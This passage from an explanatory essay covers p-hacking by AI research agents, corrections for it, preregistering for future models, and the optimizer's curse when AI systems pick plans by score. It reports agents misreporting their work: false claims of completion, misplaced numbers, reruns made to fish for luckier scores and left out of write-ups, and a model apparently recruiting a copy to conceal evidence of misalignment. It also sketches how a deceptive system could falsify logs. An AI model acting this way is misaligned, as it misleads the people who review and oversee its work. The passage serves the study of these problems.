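λ = P(agent chooses this analysis, when its p-value is this low or lower) / P(agent chooses this analysis at all).

If the agent would choose the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. We can calculate λ exactly for the researcher who tests men or women, whichever show the larger difference. She chooses the men half the time overall, but 98% of the time when their p-value is 0.04 or lower. So λ is 0.98/0.50, or 1.96, and the corrected p-value is 0.04 × 1.96, or 0.078, the same as before.

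Nobody can write down an agent's rule in this way, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate λ by repetition. They draw many random subsamples of the original data and run the agent's finished code on each, which is quick. This separates the subsamples that give a p-value at least as low as the reported one from the rest. Then they give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

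Luna had reported a p-value of 0.0123 for the think tank. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). If there were no effect, only 1.23% of datasets would be favourable, so Luna would choose this analysis at an overall rate of 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. That makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value 0.030, which is still significant. For Luna's analysis of the minimum wage, λ was 1.7 and the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043.

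In the invented employment trials, the typical multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. Gunsilius and colleagues count a corrected result as significant only if the upper end of its margin of error is below 0.05. By that standard, Luna's false-positive rate fell from 98% to 5.1%.

#### Why the agents' own corrections aren't enough

In its report on the minimum wage, Sol corrected for the 26 specifications it had run, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But the number of specifications depended on the data. Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194 on the subsamples, and in at least a quarter of its replays it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The correction therefore covered too few analyses to guarantee the usual error rate, yet it was severe enough to make the finding statistically insignificant. Replaying Sol gave a p-value of 0.053.

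#### What the correction assumes

The method needs no theory of how an agent searches, so it should survive a change of model better than most findings about agents. It does need several other things to be true:

- The agent's analysis would have been valid if someone had fixed it in advance, and the agent describes it accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent".
- The agent selects in much the same way on a subsample, often a tenth of the data, as on the full dataset.
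- The agent returns to the same analysis often enough to count. In 19 of the 99 employment trials, no replay chose the original analysis, so there was no estimate at all.
- The person who wrote the prompt did so without looking at the results and didn't revise it afterwards.

The last condition rules out much ordinary use. A user who keeps asking whether the result is significant in any week is doing part of the selecting, and a user, unlike an agent, cannot be reset to their starting state.

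The correction also requires many replays and misses some real effects. A single p-value from the employment trials took up to 640 replays. When the experimenters gave the programme a real effect on employment, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time, but the replay test detected it only 50% of the time. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. A researcher who knows what she wants to test could avoid both problems by specifying the whole analysis in the prompt.

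### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for instance by labelling thousands of documents, and they can adjust the prompt and settings. If the first prompt yields no effect, they can change these and label the documents again. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because researchers can test the model privately before filing the plan.

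Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that nobody can try yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then preregisters the exact prompts, the settings, the statistical test and the rules for handling unusable answers. She also specifies which future models will qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to check. When the first qualifying model comes out, she runs the study on it. For the models in their study, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

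The idea depends on whether a prompt that produces a false result on one model fails on the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, or configurations, on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. Any configuration that labelled at least 3% as AI counted as a successful hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labelled none as AI when given the reviews one at a time with a plain prompt, but 13% when given them in batches of ten. In the other task, the model compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days. The later day had fewer calories about half the time, and any configuration that put the figure at 53% or more counted as a hack.

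With the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. A researcher who chose the most promising configuration on purpose would still have failed at least 60% of the time. The protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the study on the same model did.

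The low threshold for a hack weakens the diary result. Random guessing on 100 pairs would give 53% or more almost a third of the time. Across all the models and configurations, only 44 of 184 usable results reached the threshold. The 76% that fell short is close to the 73% of hacks that failed on the next model, so many of the hacks were probably chance results that would have disappeared anyway. This supports the protocol in one respect, since a configuration that had "worked" was hardly more likely than any other to work again. But it isn't strong evidence that the protocol would stop a determined researcher who had found a prompt with a large and consistent bias.

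The protocol also covers only the choices that the researcher writes down, so it suits a model that labels documents according to fixed instructions. If the preregistered instruction were to find something compelling in a dataset, the new model could search as freely as the old one, and the date stamp would prove only that nobody had tried the instruction on the new model beforehand.

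## Reviewing plans written by AI systems

AI systems can search among plans as well as analyses. Suppose an education official wants to offer the memory course in 50 schools and asks an AI system how to organise it. The system writes 100 drafts, a second model scores each one for how much good it would do, and the system submits the draft with the highest score. The official sees that draft, its score and the case for it, but not the other 99 drafts.

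Like someone reading a paper that reports only one of ten outcomes, she may expect too much of the plan even if every sentence in it is true.

### How a plan can mislead without deception

The argument has four steps. The system picks the draft with the highest score. Scores contain errors. The highest score therefore tends to go to a draft that was scored too high. The official takes that score at face value, so the plan turns out worse than she expected. This can happen even if the system does not aim to mislead her, but each step is open to objection.

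Some AI systems do choose by score. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, describes research agents that repeatedly propose solutions, evaluate them and build on the results. His own method runs copies of an agent in parallel and continues from the one with the highest score. He compares it with best-of-N, a standard approach that runs an agent N times and keeps the best result. But 100 drafts may not amount to 100 separate attempts. Papailiopoulos found that a single run tends to stay among similar solutions, and if similar drafts get similar scoring errors, luck contributes less to the highest score.

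A score contains no error if a computer can check the work exactly, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, so keeping the draft that passes does no harm. But a score for a plan is a forecast, and it depends on who makes it. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a second AI judge graded 30 AI-written papers for integrity and passed 12, whereas the first judge had passed 6.

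Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when estimates contain errors, people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that, even if the estimates are unbiased. A high score is also a sign of quality, so the official gets a better plan than she would have got from a single draft, but she will still overrate it.

The last step, that she believes the score, is the weakest, because she could ignore it and judge the plan herself. If her errors were unrelated to the scoring model's, she would be right on average. But developers may well have trained that model on people's judgements of earlier plans, in which case it will tend to overrate the same things she does.

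The sources show that agents choose among candidates by score and that the chosen candidate does worse, on average, than its score suggested. It is an inference that this happens with plans that people have to approve, and that reviewers don't allow for it. The closest evidence concerns research papers written by AI systems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out experiments and write them up. Both chose which experiments to report partly by their results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check, and favoured experiments that did well on that data even when their other results were weak. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately misused its performance measures, but the way the systems selected experiments was enough to bias their papers.

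### The arithmetic of the optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper had understated these figures as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error, which a reader pointed out.

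In the official's case, the drafts differ in quality. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft's score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score, and the winning plan is worth about 1.8.

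| Drafts | Average score of the best one | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The official should halve the score rather than have the system write fewer drafts, because a longer search gives her a better plan, even though that plan falls further short of its score. More generally, she should multiply the score by the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. If the scoring error had a standard deviation of 2, for example, the best of 100 drafts would score 5.6 but be worth only 1.1.

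Van Zwet and colleagues proposed the same kind of shrinkage for medical trials. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that he published an overlapping paper a year after Smith and Winkler, and that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates how much the options really vary and pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

A second scorer also helps if its errors are unrelated to the first scorer's. Even if those errors are just as large, its score for the winning plan will average 1.8, which is correct, because the system didn't select the plan for scoring well with this scorer. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score will average 2.7. If their errors are identical, it will be 3.5 again, and the official will wrongly take it as confirmation.

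The normal distribution may make the scoring model look more reliable than it is. Suppose one draft in 100 has a serious flaw that the model mistakenly rewards with top marks. The chance of including at least one such draft is about 10% in a search of 10 drafts and 63% in a search of 100, so generating more drafts can make the submitted plan worse.

### Carrying over the remedies

As with preregistration, the official can fix her criteria before the search begins. She might require that 80% of pupils finish the course and that the plan stay within a budget. The system then can't submit a plan that helps something else, such as teachers' morale, and present that as the goal, which would be the equivalent of HARKing. But fixed criteria don't remove the optimizer's curse. In the example, the scoring rule never changed, and the best of 100 drafts still scored twice its true value. The official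 also needs a check that the search can't use, such as the independent scorer.

She can also approve the method before any plan exists, as reviewers of registered reports do. She would decide how many drafts the system writes, what scores them, which records it hands over and what further check the winning draft must pass. Deciding this early would let her improve the method before an attractive plan won her over. A journal can give a study in-principle acceptance, promising to publish whatever it finds, but an official can't sensibly promise to carry out whatever plan the search produces. She can promise to accept "no draft meets the criteria" as an answer, because otherwise the system may submit its best draft however poor it is.

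A reviewer can do the equivalent of a multiverse analysis by asking for the runners-up. In the example with 100 drafts, the second-highest scores about 3.0 and is worth about 1.5, and about 40% of the time it is a better plan than the top-scoring one. This uncertainty hardly matters if the leading drafts all recommend much the same thing, but if one recommends training the schools' own teachers and the next recommends hiring outside instructors, the scores aren't enough to choose between them.

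As in a multiverse analysis, the result depends on which alternatives are included. An AI system choosing them could pick weak ones, so the official would do better to draw them from the log herself or get a plan from another source. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used reviewers who already had a good alternative. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

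The remaining remedy is to disclose how many drafts the system wrote, though this doesn't always help. In the simple example, a plan that scores 3.5 is worth 1.8 on average whether it was the only draft or the best of 100, because the other drafts provide no further information about it. The number matters when all the drafts could share a fault. Suppose the course can't work in ordinary schools, so every plan is bad, and the scoring model wrongly passes 5% of bad plans. If the system writes 20 drafts and the scoring errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as for 20 tests of a useless treatment. An official who learns that the other 19 drafts failed has good reason to doubt the one that passed.

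A reviewer would learn more from the discarded drafts and their scores than from the number of drafts. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in AI-generated research. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Agents can keep such records on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents recorded which output file each of 1.92 million figures in their studies came from.

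### A test with conditions fixed in advance

No study described here tests these remedies on plans. The closest evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote research papers. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and specified beforehand what a successful one would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers.

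The rules were much like preregistration. For example, they required an agent to file a dated plan before its main runs and to log the approaches it abandoned. Each agent received all the conditions at the start. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, then compared every paper with its code and logs.

None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. A paper failed the check if it broke even one integrity rule, but 104 would still have failed if each paper had been allowed to break up to a tenth of the rules. Only three agents had any papers that passed the check: GPT-6-Astra with 11 of 15, GPT-5.6-Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.

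The table roughly sorts the failures in the judge's records. The last column is inferred from the definitions used for human researchers, and a paper can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Papers | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 | Error or falsification |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | Error or falsification |
| The paper falsely says that work was completed | 68 | Error or fabrication |
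| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 | Error or questionable practice |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Questionable practice |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it is meant to beat | 15 | Error or falsification |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 | Fabrication |

Most of the failures are in rows that could be either error or misconduct, because a false statement can be accidental or made up. Individual cases help a little in telling which. In one case that looks like an error, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the same faulty list, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report other cases in which a paper gave 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when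 the agent had run nine.

Carelessness was common. Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 papers and found that the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work in 58 of them. A human researcher who did this after receiving explicit rules on traceable numbers might struggle to claim honest error. But recklessness, as US rules define it, depends on indifference to a known risk, and these records don't establish such indifference in a language model.

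#### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where the false numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 appeared nowhere in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it. The researchers conclude that the typical failure is misattribution, not fabrication.

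The count alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something. When the researchers slightly altered numbers from the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry somewhere, about the same proportion as 47 out of 53. The details of the mismatches are better evidence. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave the new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the competing method. Such mistakes are easy to make when copying from a crowded results file, although the second also made the new method look better. If misplaced numbers favored the agents' own methods more often than not, that would point to selection rather than accident.

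These numbers mislead readers as badly as invented ones, whatever their origin. They are also harder to catch, because a reviewer who searches the files for a reported number will usually find it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether the number also comes from the right result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had a proper source. But most of the numbers it couldn't certify were sound too, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct.

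#### What the benchmark says about the remedies

The judge marked only 5% of the criteria on selective reporting as failed. This may be an underestimate, because 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records. Some may have lacked a log of abandoned attempts, which would make it hard for a judge to see what had been left out.

The number of failures also depends on the judge. The second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed twice as many papers in the sample of 30 as the official judge, GPT-6-Astra. GPT-6-Astra was also the best performer, so it is reassuring that both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those with downloadable weights third.

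Setting conditions in advance didn't make the agents follow them. It may still have helped, but there was no comparison group of agents without conditions. Access to the code and logs let the judges find false claims that might have looked fine in a finished paper. Fixed criteria missed some of what experts care about. The AI judge's assessments matched only about half of the 73 criticisms the scientists made of the quality and impact of a sample of the papers. Because each agent submitted one paper per problem, not the best of many, the benchmark doesn't test the optimizer's curse.

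### Choosing the luckiest run

A study by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), comes closer to that. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model, and gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

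Both agents reported better results than that. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a useless method would look good by chance. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. The runs barely differed in quality, so nearly all of the best run's advantage was luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also oversold the novelty of their methods. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

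In form, this is a questionable research practice. It also gives little support to the idea that AI systems mislead only by accident, since both agents noted in their transcripts that the reruns would falsely inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Of the four researchers with the memory course, the agents are closer to Carol, who knows what selective reporting does, than to Alice, who doesn't. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The official reviewing a plan doesn't need to settle this, because reading the log of runs, or scoring the winner again on fresh runs, would expose the inflated result in each case.

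The study covers two models and one task, but a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also made an omission in its write-up. It left out that it had got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

There is no agreed test for plans, and a plan's score of 3.5 has no known error rate, unlike a p-value from an analysis fixed in advance. The official can justify halving the score only if she knows that the quality of plans and the error in their scores vary by the same amount. An organisation that carries out many similar plans can learn how much to discount its forecasts by comparing them with the results, but it has to guess the discount for a plan that is the first of its kind.

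People also often can't replicate a plan. The SCORE project could repeat a study with new participants, but once the official has introduced the course in all 50 schools, she can't go back and try the runner-up. If the results are poor, she may not be able to tell a bad plan from bad luck. She could first try the plan in five schools chosen at random, which would work like an independent score. The trial is less useful if the harm would appear only at full scale, and dangerous if the harm would be irreversible.

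A system that sets out to deceive is the greatest difficulty, because the remedies depend on records it could falsify. It could leave drafts out of the log or write a log to suit the plan, much as Diane could file a preregistration after analysing her data. This is plausible. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, incidents that OpenAI reported to it included attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with the developers' intentions.

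Software outside the system's control could keep the log instead, which would make omissions much harder. But an accurate log shows only what the system did. If the system put the same hidden flaw in all 100 drafts, the log would be complete, the runners-up would agree with the winner, and the winner could meet every criterion the official had thought to write down.
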